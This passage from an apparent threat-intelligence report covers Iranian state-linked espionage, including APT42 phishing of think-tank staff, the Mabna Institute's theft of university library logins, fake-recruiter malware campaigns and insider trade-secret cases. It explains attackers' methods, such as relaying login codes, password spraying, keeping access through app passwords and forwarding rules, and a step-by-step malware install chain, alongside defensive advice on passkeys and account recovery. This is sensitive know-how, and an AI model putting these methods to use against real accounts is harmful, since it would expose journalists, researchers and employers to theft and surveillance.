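An investigation by Human Rights Watch (2022) and Amnesty International gives the best account of what happens next. Between September and November 2022, someone posing as a member of a Lebanese think tank used WhatsApp to invite journalists, researchers, diplomats and activists to a conference. The investigators were able to examine the login records because they helped victims secure their accounts.

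The attackers entered the accounts almost as soon as the victims gave up their codes. They stayed for about five days, until the investigators warned the victims and helped remove the attackers' device. The attackers had access to email, stored files, calendars and contacts. They copied several mailboxes by synchronising them with a Microsoft service. In at least one case they also requested a Google Takeout, which lets users export their own data and can include web searches, payments and past locations.

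The victims told Human Rights Watch that they had not noticed the activity. Google recorded it in the accounts' security pages but left no lasting warning in the inbox. The attackers usually connected through a commercial service that hides a user's location, but one connection came from an Iranian internet address. The investigators attributed the campaign to APT42 with high confidence, based on that connection and on similarities in code and targets.

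When a victim's login also opens an employer's systems, the operators can reach the employer's files. In 2022 and 2023 they entered the Microsoft cloud accounts of legal and non-profit organisations in the United States and Britain. Rozmann and colleagues found that the operators had searched for documents on Iran and the Persian Gulf, and in one case browsed files on the Middle East and the war in Ukraine. The operators cleared the browser history after reading and tried to send files to an outside account named after the victim's organisation, so that the transfer would look less suspicious in the records.

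The hackers also try to keep their access. APT42 often changes the recovery email address so that it can reset the password later, or creates an "app password", which lets older programs read mail without a second factor. A victim who changes only the main password may leave the hackers a way back in.

A stolen mailbox also helps the operators find and approach new targets. *Operation SpoofedScholars*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, which calls the group TA453, lists contacts and access for future phishing among the group's aims. Recipients have little reason to suspect a message that comes from a colleague's real account and continues a conversation they remember. However, in the campaigns since 2020 for which investigators have published details, the operators mostly wrote from new accounts under borrowed or invented names, so it is unclear how often they send phishing messages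 from stolen accounts. Contacts who live in Iran may be in more danger than the account's owner, because the IRGC's Intelligence Organization can arrest them.

### From conference invitations to wartime round tables

The method has changed little since 2020. That year the group posed as the organisers of the Munich Security Conference and of a policy summit in Saudi Arabia, and wrote to more than 100 prominent people in nearly perfect English. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks target international conference attendees* (2020) reported that the group had compromised "several" of them, including former ambassadors.

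In early 2021 the operators posed as scholars at SOAS, a college of the University of London, and invited Middle East experts to an online conference. When one target demanded a written proposal, they supplied it. Their registration link led to the real website of SOAS's radio station, which they had hacked, so checking the address would not have exposed the fraud. They also pressed targets to log in at an agreed time, when an operator would be online. Proofpoint inferred that they planned to test each password by hand as it arrived. The 2025 page made the same live exchange easier to manage.

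After Mandiant described APT42's web domains in May 2024, the group registered at least a dozen more in the same style, according to DomainTools' *CHARMING KITTEN* (2024). DomainTools could not confirm whom the new domains targeted.

A campaign in the summer of 2025 was harder to attribute. In June someone posing as Suzanne Maloney, who directs the foreign policy programme at the Brookings Institution, wrote to more than 20 people at a single American think tank. They worked on subjects as varied as advanced technology, economic security and global health, but all received the same proposal to collaborate on social change in Iran. Later messages to an academic also used the name of Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute. Proofpoint's *Crossed wires* assigned the activity to a new, provisional group, UNK_SmudgedSerpent.

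The person posing as Maloney was more cautious than APT42 usually is and insisted on verifying the target's identity first. When the target became suspicious of a login page, the operators removed the password requirement and offered a folder of documents instead. One file installed a legitimate program that IT departments use to control computers remotely. The operators used it to install a second program of the same kind, perhaps because the password theft had failed or because they suspected investigators were watching.

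The campaign's friendly opening resembled APT42's work, its web domains resembled those of Screening Serpens, and its remote-control software was similar to software MuddyWater had used. Proofpoint suggested that the groups might share contractors, suppliers or staff, but could not establish which. The evidence is therefore not enough to attribute the campaign to APT42.

The 2026 war did not interrupt this kind of spying. In February, before the war began, an operator posing as Michael McManus, head of research at the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, invited someone at an American think tank to a round table on air defence in the Middle East. The first message went to a personal account and the later ones to the work accounts of further targets. The operator first sent a harmless PDF of the proposal. On 8 March, eight days after the first strikes, the operator sent a second "PDF"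 that led to a false login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. According to Proofpoint's *Iran conflict drives heightened espionage activity against Middle East targets* (2026), this was the only campaign by a known Iranian group that the company had seen since the war began.

Other reports from 2026 contain less detail. In January the researcher Nariman Gharib said IRGC intelligence was sending suspicious WhatsApp links and meeting invitations to people abroad who work on Iran, according to Shehadi (2026) in *Iran phishing campaign targets critics abroad despite internet shutdown*. In August Israel's security service and cyber agency warned journalists of a new wave of Iranian phishing, according to The Yeshiva World's *IRANIAN CYBER THREAT*.

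The published figures allow only a rough comparison:

| Campaign | Borrowed or invented identity | Approached | Known to be compromised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Conference organisers | More than 100 people | "Several" | Microsoft |
| 2021 | SOAS scholars | Fewer than ten organisations | Not published | Proofpoint |
| September–November 2022 | Member of a Lebanese think tank | 20 people | At least 3 | Human Rights Watch |
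| June 2025 | Cybersecurity company staff | Not published | Not published | Check Point Research |
| June–August 2025 (group uncertain) | Suzanne Maloney, Patrick Clawson | More than 20 people at one think tank, then individuals | Not published | Proofpoint |
| February–March 2026 | Michael McManus | One person, then several more | Not published | Proofpoint |

The 2022 figures are the most useful because the investigators did not rely on one company's customers. The attackers' links ended in only five characters, so the investigators could try the possible combinations. They found 44 working links, many of which opened a page that displayed the target's email address. At least three accounts out of 20 (15 per cent) were compromised. The true number may be higher because three of the people the investigators contacted never replied, and the known victims had been unaware of the theft. The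 rate for 2020 may look lower simply because the 100 or more people counted included everyone who received an invitation, whether or not the operators pursued them further.

A false invitation alone does not show that Iran sent it. In *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*, Jones (2026) reports that a group linked to China phished American AI policy experts for their passwords to learn about US strategy and regulation.

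### Defences, and what passkeys leave open

Before reaching any login page, recipients can protect themselves most easily by contacting the supposed sender through a number or address on the institution's own website, and by insisting on hosting the meeting themselves. Talking to the correspondent is a weaker check, because the operators in 2021 were willing to hold video calls.

In 2020 Microsoft advised that two-factor authentication would stop most attacks like the one it had found. In 2022 Human Rights Watch found that APT42's fake login pages could get past every form of two-factor authentication except a hardware security key.

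Like hardware keys, passkeys resist the relay. A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the user's phone, computer or hardware key holds the secret one, which works only for that site's web domain. At each login, the site sends a new random number, the device signs it with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. On a fake page, the browser reports the fake domain and the device finds no matching key. Even if the device produced a signature, the signed data would include the fake domain, so the real site would reject it. The operators also can't ask the user for a code, because the user never sees one.

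This protection is incomplete if the account still accepts weaker sign-in methods. A phishing page can display a false message that the passkey has failed and request a texted code instead. Google recommends its free Advanced Protection Program to people at high risk. The programme also disables app passwords, which are one way APT42 keeps its access to accounts.

A passkey does not help when the victim approves the attacker's access on the genuine site. Microsoft (2026) described intrusions, not attributed to Iran, in which callers posing as a company's IT helpdesk told employees to update their passkeys. In some cases the employee entered a code on Microsoft's real login page, which authorised the attackers' software. Microsoft (2025) advises organisations to block this type of login where possible. It also warns of malicious apps that ask the user for permission to read an account and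 then keep that access.

Attackers can also steal an existing session. After a login, the service gives the browser a token, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Anyone who copies a working token can often use the account without passing the login checks.

Hackers can also use malware to take information from a device that is already signed in, without needing a password. In September 2026, British, American and Dutch agencies described malware that Iranian state hackers had used since at least 2025 (National Cyber Security Centre, *Iranian Cyber Targeting of Dissidents, Activists and Journalists*, 2026). The agencies did not name APT42. The hackers built trust over WhatsApp, Telegram or similar services, sometimes posing as someone the target knew, and then sent a file disguised as an ordinary program or as MRI scan results. On Windows computers, the malware could capture the screen,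 record through the microphone and copy email and chat data. Personal details of some victims later appeared on pro-Iranian leak sites.

These hackers often tried a target's work computer first. If that failed or seemed too risky, they asked the target to open a file on a personal device, which the employer's security software didn't cover. Issuing hardware keys only for work accounts leaves a similar gap, because APT42 also looks for private email addresses.

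Account recovery is another weak point. Someone who loses the device that holds a passkey needs another way into the account, and an attacker who can use that route does not need the passkey. In some of the 2026 intrusions Microsoft investigated, the attackers had apparently registered their own authenticator app days before using it. After a suspected theft, the victim therefore needs to end all open sessions and remove unfamiliar devices, apps and second factors, as well as change the password. The victim also needs to check the recovery address and mail-forwarding rules, since a forwarding rule left in place can keep sending copies of new messages to the attackers.

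## Bulk theft of research from universities

The Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, collected thousands of academics' passwords, largely because they gave access to university libraries. APT42, by contrast, may write to one scholar for weeks to get into one mailbox. In March 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with running the Mabna scheme or hacking for it. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment*, whose contents are allegations. Prosecutors believed that all nine defendants were in Iran.

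### The company and its customers

Gholamreza Rafatnejad and Ehsan Mohammadi founded the Mabna Institute in about 2013 to get foreign scientific material for Iranian universities and research organisations. Mohammadi managed the company and its money. Rafatnejad organised the hacking of universities and dealt with the contact in the Revolutionary Guards (IRGC) who paid for parts of it. Prosecutors allege that Mabna ran the university campaign on the Guards' behalf and also took contracts from other government bodies and private clients.

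One private client was Abdollah Karima, a businessman whose company, Falinoos, sold academic material. Karima had contracts with several Iranian public universities and paid Mabna for some of the hacking that supplied them. The hacker Mostafa Sadeghi broke into more than 1,000 professors' accounts, about one in eight of those compromised. He also trained Rafatnejad and had a financial interest in one of Karima's websites.

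### How the hackers took and used library logins

The hackers looked up a professor's interests and publications, then emailed the professor, posing as a professor at another university. They mentioned a recent article by the recipient and expressed interest in several others, with links. Some links led to a copy of the recipient's university login page, at a web address that closely resembled the real one. The hackers expected professors to assume they had been logged out and to enter their passwords again.

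A less personal version imitated a notice from the university library. Crane Hassold of PhishLabs, a company that tracks phishing, came across it in December 2017 and named the senders Silent Librarian. In his testimony to Congress, *Scholars or Spies*, Hassold (2018) described emails that gave the real library's contact details and sometimes an invented librarian's name to suit the country, such as "Shinsuke Hamada" for a Japanese university. The emails went to students as well as staff. Their wording had barely changed since 2013, probably because it still worked.

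Hassold concluded that Silent Librarian and the Mabna Institute were probably the same group, because their methods matched and Sadeghi appeared to run a website that sold the stolen logins. Proofpoint calls the group TA407, and Secureworks, another security company, calls it Cobalt Dickens. MITRE ATT&CK's *Silent Librarian* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, lists all three as names for the same group.

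The fake pages were simpler than APT42's. Secureworks' *COBALT DICKENS Goes Back to School Again* describes pages from 2019 that saved the password in a text file and then sent the victim's browser to the real library site. That design did not relay login codes to an operator, so a second factor would probably have defeated it. Some universities introduced one specifically because of this group.

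A university pays publishers for access to their journals, and anyone with a valid login can use its library system from anywhere. The hackers used the professors' logins to copy journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books to servers outside the United States. Hassold told Congress some downloads were so large that entire universities lost access to the journal databases.

### The figures, and what the $3.4 billion measures

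The 2018 figures below come mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*. The department's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) summarises a broader indictment that prosecutors unsealed in August 2026.

| Measure | March 2018 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 9 | 17, including the original 9 |
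| Professors' accounts targeted | More than 100,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Professors' accounts compromised | 7,998, of which 3,768 in the US | About 8,000 |
| US universities | 144 | 144 |
| Foreign universities | 176 in 21 countries | 178 in 22 countries |
| Academic data copied | 31.5 terabytes | 31.5 terabytes |
| Cost to US universities of obtaining the material | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
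| US companies | At least 36 | At least 42 |
| Foreign companies | At least 11 | At least 11 |

The hackers stole the passwords of at most 8 per cent of the professors they targeted. The 31.5 terabytes they took average about four gigabytes per compromised account, enough for some 2,000 articles of two megabytes each. On the same day, one official put the stolen data at 8 billion double-sided pages and another put it at 35 billion pages.

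According to the indictment, the $3.4 billion is what the targeted material cost the American universities "to procure and access". In *United States v. Gholamreza Rafatnejad*, his remarks to the press, chief prosecutor Berman said the universities had to pay that much for the information, while the hackers got it for free. That is about $24 million for each American university over roughly five years, though the indictment does not show the calculation. The universities would have spent this money whether or not anyone hacked them, and they still had the material afterwards.

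The $3.4 billion therefore does not measure the value of lost secrets. Journal articles are not secret, since any subscriber can read them, and the figure would be the same whether an unpublished discovery was worth far more than the university's journal budget or nothing at all. It also leaves out what foreign universities paid and any sales that publishers lost in Iran. Even so, Proofpoint's *Threat Actor Profile* lists it as a loss of intellectual property, and Greig (2026) reports it as damages in *Iranian accused of hacking American universities extradited from Montenegro*.

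The 2026 charges contain a smaller figure that does measure harm, the more than $20 million that companies and at least two government bodies spent investigating and repairing intrusions. Greig attributes this cost to the universities, but the Justice Department does not.

### Stolen articles at 60 cents each

Karima's company ran Megapaper, a website that sold copies of stolen material to customers in Iran, including public universities. A related site, Gigapaper, sold access to professors' accounts, which let customers search a foreign university's library themselves.

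Hassold found a third shop, Uniaccount, which had operated since at least early 2015 and displayed a count of more than a million visitors. A single article cost 2,000 tomans, or about 60 US cents. A two-month membership cost about $5, and a "golden" one cost about $15 and included passwords for what the site called the best universities. Purchased accounts came with a one-month warranty, under which the buyer received a new account if the university closed the first. The sellers therefore needed a steady supply of newly stolen passwords.

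### Password guessing at companies and government agencies

The institute's hackers used a different method, called password spraying, against companies. They collected employees' names and email addresses from the internet, then tried common passwords on as many accounts as possible. Trying only a few passwords on each account made the accounts less likely to lock. The method doesn't require a deceptive email, but it works only if some employees have weak passwords.

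The 2018 indictment listed American victims by type, including 11 technology companies, three academic publishers, five consulting firms and a biotechnology company. Once inside an account, the hackers copied the whole mailbox and in many cases set up a rule that forwarded new messages to them.

They also used password spraying to steal logins from the US Department of Labor, the states of Hawaii and Indiana, the United Nations, UNICEF and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Berman pointed out that the energy commission holds details of some of the country's most sensitive infrastructure. The indictment does not allege that the hackers obtained those details.

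The 2026 indictment adds the television company HBO to the named targets. Behzad Mesri, one of the new defendants, already faced separate charges of hacking HBO and trying to extort about $6 million in bitcoin from it.

### New web addresses each academic year

The phishing continued after the charges. By 11 April 2018, less than three weeks later, Hassold had seen 27 new fake sites aimed at 20 universities. Secureworks found another wave that August. In July and August 2019, it found at least 20 new web domains aimed at more than 60 universities. By then Secureworks had counted at least 380 targeted universities in over 30 countries, though it did not establish how many had passwords stolen.

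The attacks followed the academic calendar. Proofpoint listed four of the group's domains in use in January 2019, 19 in August and 16 in September. Most used free web addresses, and many had free security certificates, so a blocked site cost almost nothing to replace. The group also used stolen accounts at one university to send phishing emails to the next. One fake page reproduced a university's current weather warning, but another, put up in August 2019, came from a copy made in May 2017.

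The group returned in autumn 2020 with new domains. ThreatDown's *Silent Librarian APT right on schedule for 20/21 academic year* lists 25 sites that imitated those of 21 universities, including Cambridge, Toronto and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. Several imitated a general university login or a course website instead of a library page. Some of the servers were in Iran, where Western police could not expect help shutting them down.

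The security company RiskIQ found a similar campaign, which it called Shadow Academy, against 20 universities between July and October 2020. The methods resembled Mabna's, but ITPro's *20 Universities targeted by “Shadow Academy” hackers* describes the two only as possibly related.

There is no good public evidence that Silent Librarian is still attacking universities in 2026. Malpedia, a reference site for malware researchers, lists no report on the group newer than RiskIQ's from December 2020, and prosecutors in the 2026 indictment date the university campaign only "through at least December 2017". The group may have stopped, or changed its methods so much that security companies no longer recognise it. Companies may also have lost interest in publishing on such a familiar kind of phishing.

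A court may now examine some of the older evidence. Police in Montenegro arrested Amir Barati, one of the new defendants, while he was on holiday in June 2026, and Greig reported his extradition to the United States on 1 October. Prosecutors accuse Barati of drafting phishing emails, compiling lists of targets and exchanging stolen logins.

### A state programme or a business?

One explanation of the scheme is that Iran's government used it to gain foreign technology. The strongest evidence is the allegation that the Guards funded part of the university campaign and received stolen data and logins. The US Treasury took the same view when it sanctioned the institute in 2018. The Iran Primer's *US Sanctions Iranian Hacking Network* quotes a Treasury official as saying that the Guards had "outsourced" the intrusions. Some of the victims also fit this explanation. Students looking for cheap articles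 would have little use for mailboxes at an energy regulator, and Defense One (2026) reports that the hackers allegedly targeted defence contractors too. Hassold noted that most of the universities were prominent in research, technology or medicine, and that the group had also targeted Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

But American prosecutors have not published payments or messages showing what the Guards ordered. ThreatDown argues that sanctions make such theft a national interest for Iran. Sanctions do give Iran a motive, but that does not show that the Guards ordered the theft. ThreatDown also calls the attacks "well funded", though free domains and old copies of web pages hardly suggest a large budget.

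The other explanation is that Mabna's hackers and their partners were making money by supplying Iranians with foreign research that sanctions or high prices kept from them. Outsiders could check part of the evidence, because the shops were public websites with prices and a warranty. The hackers took material from every field, including the social sciences, which fits stocking a general library better than searching for military technology. Proofpoint calls the group "financially motivated", and the indictment itself charges the defendants with hacking for private financial gain. The evidence doesn't show why customers bought from these sites. Some may have been unable to pay foreign publishers because of sanctions, and others may have found the legal price too high.

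In August 2026 the United States sanctioned five people linked to Mabna and listed 30 cryptocurrency addresses belonging to four of them. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs traced about $16.8 million to these addresses, dating back to 2018 (Muncaster, 2026, *US Sanctions Mabna Institute Hackers for Iranian Cyber-Attacks*). Most of it was in addresses linked to Keyvan Fayaz, who TRM Labs suggests may have been a treasurer for the hacking business. The money supports the view that these people hacked for profit, but it probably did not come from selling articles, because at 60 cents each that would have taken about 28 million sales.

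The two explanations are compatible, since a contractor can deliver a file to the Guards and sell the same file to a student. The ordinary customers also included public universities, which are part of the state. The evidence best supports the explanation that this was a private business that the Guards used and partly paid for. It does not show that the Guards chose most of the material, or that any of it advanced a particular Iranian weapon or product.

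### What a stolen login opens in a laboratory

A library-only login gives an intruder access to the university's subscribed journals, books and databases, and to theses on its network. This access can save a research group a good deal of money and help it keep up with its field. It does not extend to laboratory computers, which may hold raw measurements, unpublished code and designs. Prosecutors list journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books as the items stolen from universities. They also use the broader phrase "academic data and intellectual property", so the hackers may have taken unpublished work too, but the public charges include no specific example.

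The fake general login pages of 2020 were potentially more serious than the library pages because many universities use one password for several services. An intruder with that password may also be able to read a professor's email and shared folders, including any data sent by colleagues. How much more the intruder can reach depends on whether the laboratory keeps its files behind the same login and whether it requires a second factor or a separate account. Controlling an instrument or copying a protected research server would usually take another break-in or help from someone who already has access.

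## Fake recruiters, false identities and insiders

An employee who opens a malicious file at work can give hackers access that a stolen library password does not. Iranian groups have spent months or years befriending employees under false names, and one group now uses job offers in much the same way. American and Israeli prosecutors have also accused people of knowingly spying for Iran. A separate American case against three Silicon Valley engineers involves files that the accused allegedly opened in Iran, but the charges do not include espionage.

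### Years of friendship before the first malicious file

In May 2014 the American security company iSight Partners exposed a network it called Newscaster, made up of more than a dozen fake personas on Facebook, LinkedIn and similar sites. Some posed as journalists at NewsOnAir, a fake news site that republished articles from real outlets under the personas' names. Others claimed to work for defence contractors. The operators first befriended a target's colleagues, relatives or old classmates, so that the target would see familiar names among the stranger's contacts. Their early messages were harmless, but later ones led to fake login pages or malware.

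The network had been running since 2011 and had connected on social media with about 2,000 people, including American military officers, diplomats and congressional staff. iSight could not say how many accounts the hackers had broken into or what they had taken. It linked the network to Iran partly because the operators kept Tehran working hours, with a half-day on Thursday and little activity on Friday.

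In early 2017, hackers used the persona of "Mia Ash", supposedly a photographer in London, in an operation against mainly Saudi organisations. They turned to this persona after ordinary phishing had probably failed, according to SecureWorks' *The Curious Case of Mia Ash*. Posing as Ash, they contacted one employee on LinkedIn on 13 January and later discussed photography with the employee on Facebook. On 12 February they sent a spreadsheet called "Copy of Photography Survey" and urged the employee to open it at work, according to IBTimes UK's *Mia Ash was never real*. The spreadsheet contained macros, small programs that run inside a document. Enabling them would install PupyRAT, a freely available tool for controlling a computer remotely.

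This approach took only a month, but Threatpost reported that the hackers had maintained the persona for years. It is unclear whether any of the intended victims fell for it.

Hackers posing as "Marcella Flores", an invented aerobics instructor, spent months befriending an employee of a small subsidiary of an aerospace defence contractor. The first Flores profiles date from about 2018, according to OODA Loop, and the emails to the target went back to at least November 2020. In early June 2021 the hackers used the friendship to send malware called LEMPO, which could survive a restart, survey the computer and send information out. Proofpoint's *I Knew You Were Trouble* attributes the operation to TA456, an Iranian state-aligned group that other companies call Tortoiseshell or Imperial Kitten. Proofpoint thinks the group targets small suppliers to reach the larger contractors they serve. It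 describes the operation as an attempt and does not report a theft.

Months of friendly messages can overcome the suspicion that a single email would arouse, and they give the operator time to learn where the target works and on which computer. But the operator has to spend those months on a target who may never open the file. In the Mia Ash case, the hackers seem to have made this effort only after an easier method had failed.

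### Job offers from Screening Serpens

A fake recruiter can skip most of the effort of befriending a target, because job seekers expect messages from strangers, with documents attached and perhaps a test to complete. They also have good reason not to mention these messages to colleagues.

Screening Serpens, the Guards-affiliated group that Check Point Research calls Nimbus Manticore, specialises in fake recruitment. In 2025 it posed as recruiters for aerospace, defence and telecoms companies, focusing on Denmark, Sweden and Portugal, according to Check Point's *Nimbus Manticore Deploys New Malware Targeting Europe* (2025).

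In May 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported six new remote-access tools that the group had deployed between February and April. They are variants of two malware families, MiniUpdate and a new version of MiniJunk. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026), published the same month, describes a new tool called MiniFast. Several of MiniFast's file fingerprints match those Unit 42 lists for MiniUpdate, so the two companies were studying the same malware under different names.

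| Date in 2026 | What the target saw | Apparent target | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Job offers, one in the name of the consulting firm Accenture | A technology professional in the Middle East; organisations in Saudi Arabia and Australia | MiniJunk |
| 26 March | Vacancies at a large airline | United States | MiniUpdate |
| 26 March | A video-meeting invitation and installer | Israel | MiniUpdate |
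| 27 March | A "Meeting Room" window asking for a meeting link | United States | MiniJunk |
| 15–17 April | The same kind of decoy as in March | United Arab Emirates and another Middle Eastern country | MiniUpdate |
| April | A fake download page for SQL Developer, a database tool | Anyone searching for the tool | MiniUpdate |

Unit 42 inferred most of the targets from uploads to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. An upload from the United States suggests an American target, but the uploader may not have been the person who received the file. Neither company said how many victims there were.

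The airline campaign worked as follows:

1. The target received an archive of detailed job descriptions, including one for a senior software engineer, and a second archive called "Hiring Portal". The airline's own systems showed no sign of a break-in.
2. To open the supposed portal, the target ran Setup.exe, a genuine Microsoft program. Next to it was a settings file that the program reads as it starts. The hackers had written this file to make the program load their code first and to switch off a log that security software uses to watch for malware.
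3. An error message reported that the program could not connect to a "survey server", so the target would assume that the portal was broken.
4. Meanwhile the malware copied itself to a folder with an innocent name and scheduled itself to start every morning at 09:30. It then asked the hackers' servers, most of them on Microsoft's cloud, for instructions. The operators could run commands, copy files and load more software.

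The February approach to the technology professional was more personal. The hackers had noticed that this person was looking for work and sent a link that appeared to lead to a well-known employment website. The link did not work. Unit 42 thinks this was deliberate, because it gave the hackers a reason to offer the "application portal" as a download instead. Preparation for that campaign began in late 2025, before the war, and the group kept producing new versions once the fighting began.

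Check Point Research believes that the hackers used AI to write some of the new malware, citing long descriptive names in the code and elaborate error handling around trivial operations. A careful human programmer could write in the same style. Unit 42 noticed that the hackers had left their server addresses readable in MiniUpdate but had heavily disguised the code of MiniJunk, and suggested that the reason was either haste or a second team of developers.

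Check Point Research attributes the choice of aviation and software companies to the Guards' intelligence priorities. Engineers are also practical targets because they often hold passwords to source code, servers and databases that most of their colleagues cannot open, and they are used to installing unfamiliar tools and taking coding tests when they apply for jobs. The operators of the SQL Developer page did not need a recruiter. They registered dozens of websites that linked to the page, and it ranked high on Bing and DuckDuckGo. Anyone who searches for that tool probably has access to a database.

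A candidate who opens the file on a home computer may expose little of their current employer's data, unless that computer also holds work passwords. Employers can reduce the risk by giving engineers an isolated machine for testing unknown software, but few people will use a company machine to apply for a job elsewhere. Candidates are safer if they find the vacancy on the hiring company's website and refuse any application that requires running a program.

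### Recruitment sites of uncertain origin

Some fake job sites were designed to collect information about the applicants themselves. *I Spy With My Little Eye* (Rozmann, Koksal and Bock, 2024) described more than 35 websites that posed as recruitment firms connected with Israel between 2017 and March 2024. Most were in Persian, and some were in Arabic for people linked to the Syrian security services or Hezbollah. The sites invited current and former members of Iran's security organisations, especially those with computer skills, to enter their home address, education and work history.

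Three researchers at Google's subsidiary Mandiant concluded with high confidence that the sites served the Iranian government. If so, the sites were traps to show Tehran which Iranians might work for a foreign intelligence service. But others had earlier suspected Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and in March 2025 Google added a notice that it was reviewing the assessment because of new evidence.

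It is unclear who ran the sites. The Israeli flags and phone numbers are consistent with either an Iranian trap or a real Israeli attempt to recruit Iranians, and the researchers who reported the overlap with APT42 described it as weak. An Iranian who filled in the form took a serious risk in either case, since a genuine application to an Israeli service would be just as dangerous if Tehran discovered it.

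### Monica Witt and the Israelis hired online

Monica Witt, a former US Air Force counterintelligence specialist, allegedly helped Iran choose its targets. In February 2019 American prosecutors charged Witt, alleging that she had moved to Iran in 2013, revealed a secret programme and the identity of an American intelligence officer, and compiled files on former colleagues. They also charged four Iranian hackers with using false Facebook accounts to send malware to some of those colleagues in 2014 and 2015. One account copied the name and photographs of a real colleague. Prosecutors later added one of the four, Behzad Mesri, to the Mabna case.

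If the charges are true, Witt, a defector, supplied personal knowledge of targets that the operators of Mia Ash and Marcella Flores had to gather over months of conversation. Witt was in Iran when prosecutors announced the charges and has not stood trial.

Iranian handlers also hire people who have no secrets to offer. Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, has described many cases in which a stranger on Telegram offered an Israeli money for a small task, such as spraying graffiti. The stranger then asked the recruit to photograph sensitive places or commit violence. The first task shows whether the recruit will obey, and probably gives the handler something to threaten them with later.

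In October 2024 Israeli authorities accused seven Israelis who had immigrated from Azerbaijan of carrying out about 600 tasks over two years, including photographing air bases. That month they also accused another man of agreeing to kill an Israeli scientist for $100,000. Such recruits can reach places and people that a hacker in Tehran cannot, but handlers who hire strangers cheaply must expect many of them to be caught.

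### The three engineers in the Google case

A federal grand jury in California indicted three engineers on 18 February 2026 for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Samaneh Ghandali worked on chip security at Google, where her sister Soroor was briefly an intern. Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked for a second company, which Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* identifies as the chipmaker Qualcomm. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026) sets out the alleged steps:

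- **August 2021 to July 2023:** Samaneh Ghandali sent more than 300 Google files to a messaging platform based outside the United States, in channels named after the three defendants. Soroor Ghandali sent over 35 more during her internship in 2022. The files included security designs and attack plans for Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones.
- **May 2022 to July 2023:** Google files reached Khosravi's work laptop at the second company and Soroor Ghandali's at a third.
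- **July and August 2023:** Google detected Samaneh Ghandali's uploads and cut off her access. She signed a statement that she had shared nothing with anyone outside the company. On the same day, someone using a laptop linked to the couple searched for ways to delete messages.
- **August 2023 to March 2024:** Samaneh Ghandali's phone took photographs of Khosravi's computer screens. The FBI later found more than 800 photographs of screens showing material from Google or the second company.
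- **December 2023:** The phone took about 24 photographs on the night before the couple flew to Iran. While they were there, someone opened at least 19 of them on Samaneh Ghandali's laptop, and Khosravi opened or downloaded other files belonging to his employer.

Prosecutors do not allege that the Iranian state directed the thefts, paid for them or received any of the files. American law treats a theft meant to benefit a foreign government as economic espionage. The prosecutors instead charged obstruction and theft of trade secrets, which requires only an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. They allege that the defendants opened files in Iran, but identify no recipients other than the defendants themselves. Two of the defendants had Google's files on laptops belonging to other chip companies, which would also fit a theft meant to help their careers.

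Public statements about the case have gone further. *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, quotes the chief prosecutor, Craig Missakian, promising to pursue people who steal technology "to benefit countries that wish us ill". According to the indictment, Khosravi was once a lieutenant in the Iranian army, but military service is compulsory for Iranian men, so this is weak evidence of a current tie to the state.

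Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026. The court released all three on bond ($150,000 each for the couple and $75,000 for Soroor Ghandali) and agreed to end their house arrest. By early December, news outlets had reported no trial date.

The alleged thefts also show how hard it is to stop someone with legitimate access. Google's systems recorded transfers to the messaging platform, but by the prosecutors' dates, detection came almost two years after Samaneh Ghandali's first upload. Photographing a screen involves no file transfer to record. The third company hired Samaneh Ghandali in May 2024, less than two months after the FBI searched her home, and the second company employed Khosravi until August 2025. The indictment does not explain what either employer knew.

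A similar prosecution shows how hard it is to prove a link to a foreign state. Earlier in 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* report that in August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out those for espionage. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government.

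### Pressure through relatives, and the cost of suspicion

Iran's security services can pressure people abroad by threatening their relatives in Iran. The best-documented targets are journalists. Iranian officials have interrogated relatives of BBC Persian staff and confiscated their passports, and in 2017 a court froze the Iranian assets of more than 150 current and former employees and contributors. These measures were meant to make the journalists stop working or to punish them for continuing.

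Threats against relatives in Iran could make an engineer copy a file or introduce a colleague to a stranger. A request passed on by a parent in Tehran might be enough. Such coercion would seldom become public, because an engineer who reported it would have to admit to a breach and put the family at further risk. It is therefore unknown how often this happens to technology staff. The Google indictment does not allege such coercion.

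Birthplace is a poor guide to who will steal. Employers have some reason to watch their Iranian-born staff more closely, because the Iranian state can put pressure on people through family in Iran. But that scrutiny would have missed Witt, and it would not protect an engineer of any nationality who opens a fake job offer. Most of the people watched would also be innocent, because the great majority of Iranian-born engineers have done nothing wrong.

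Suspicion can also make coercion more effective. An engineer who expects to lose a job or a security clearance for reporting a threat has a reason to keep quiet, and the Iranian officer can then also threaten to reveal that the engineer hid it. An employer is more likely to hear of a threat early if staff can report it in confidence without losing their jobs. Many of those affected left Iran because they opposed its government, which may regard them as enemies.

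Public accounts can blur differences in legal status between people of Iranian origin. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) describes all three defendants as Iranian nationals, but according to the indictment, Samaneh Ghandali became an American citizen in about 2018 and Khosravi became a permanent resident a year later. Their status matters because American export rules restrict which technology a company may show to some foreign employees, but do not treat citizens or permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born.

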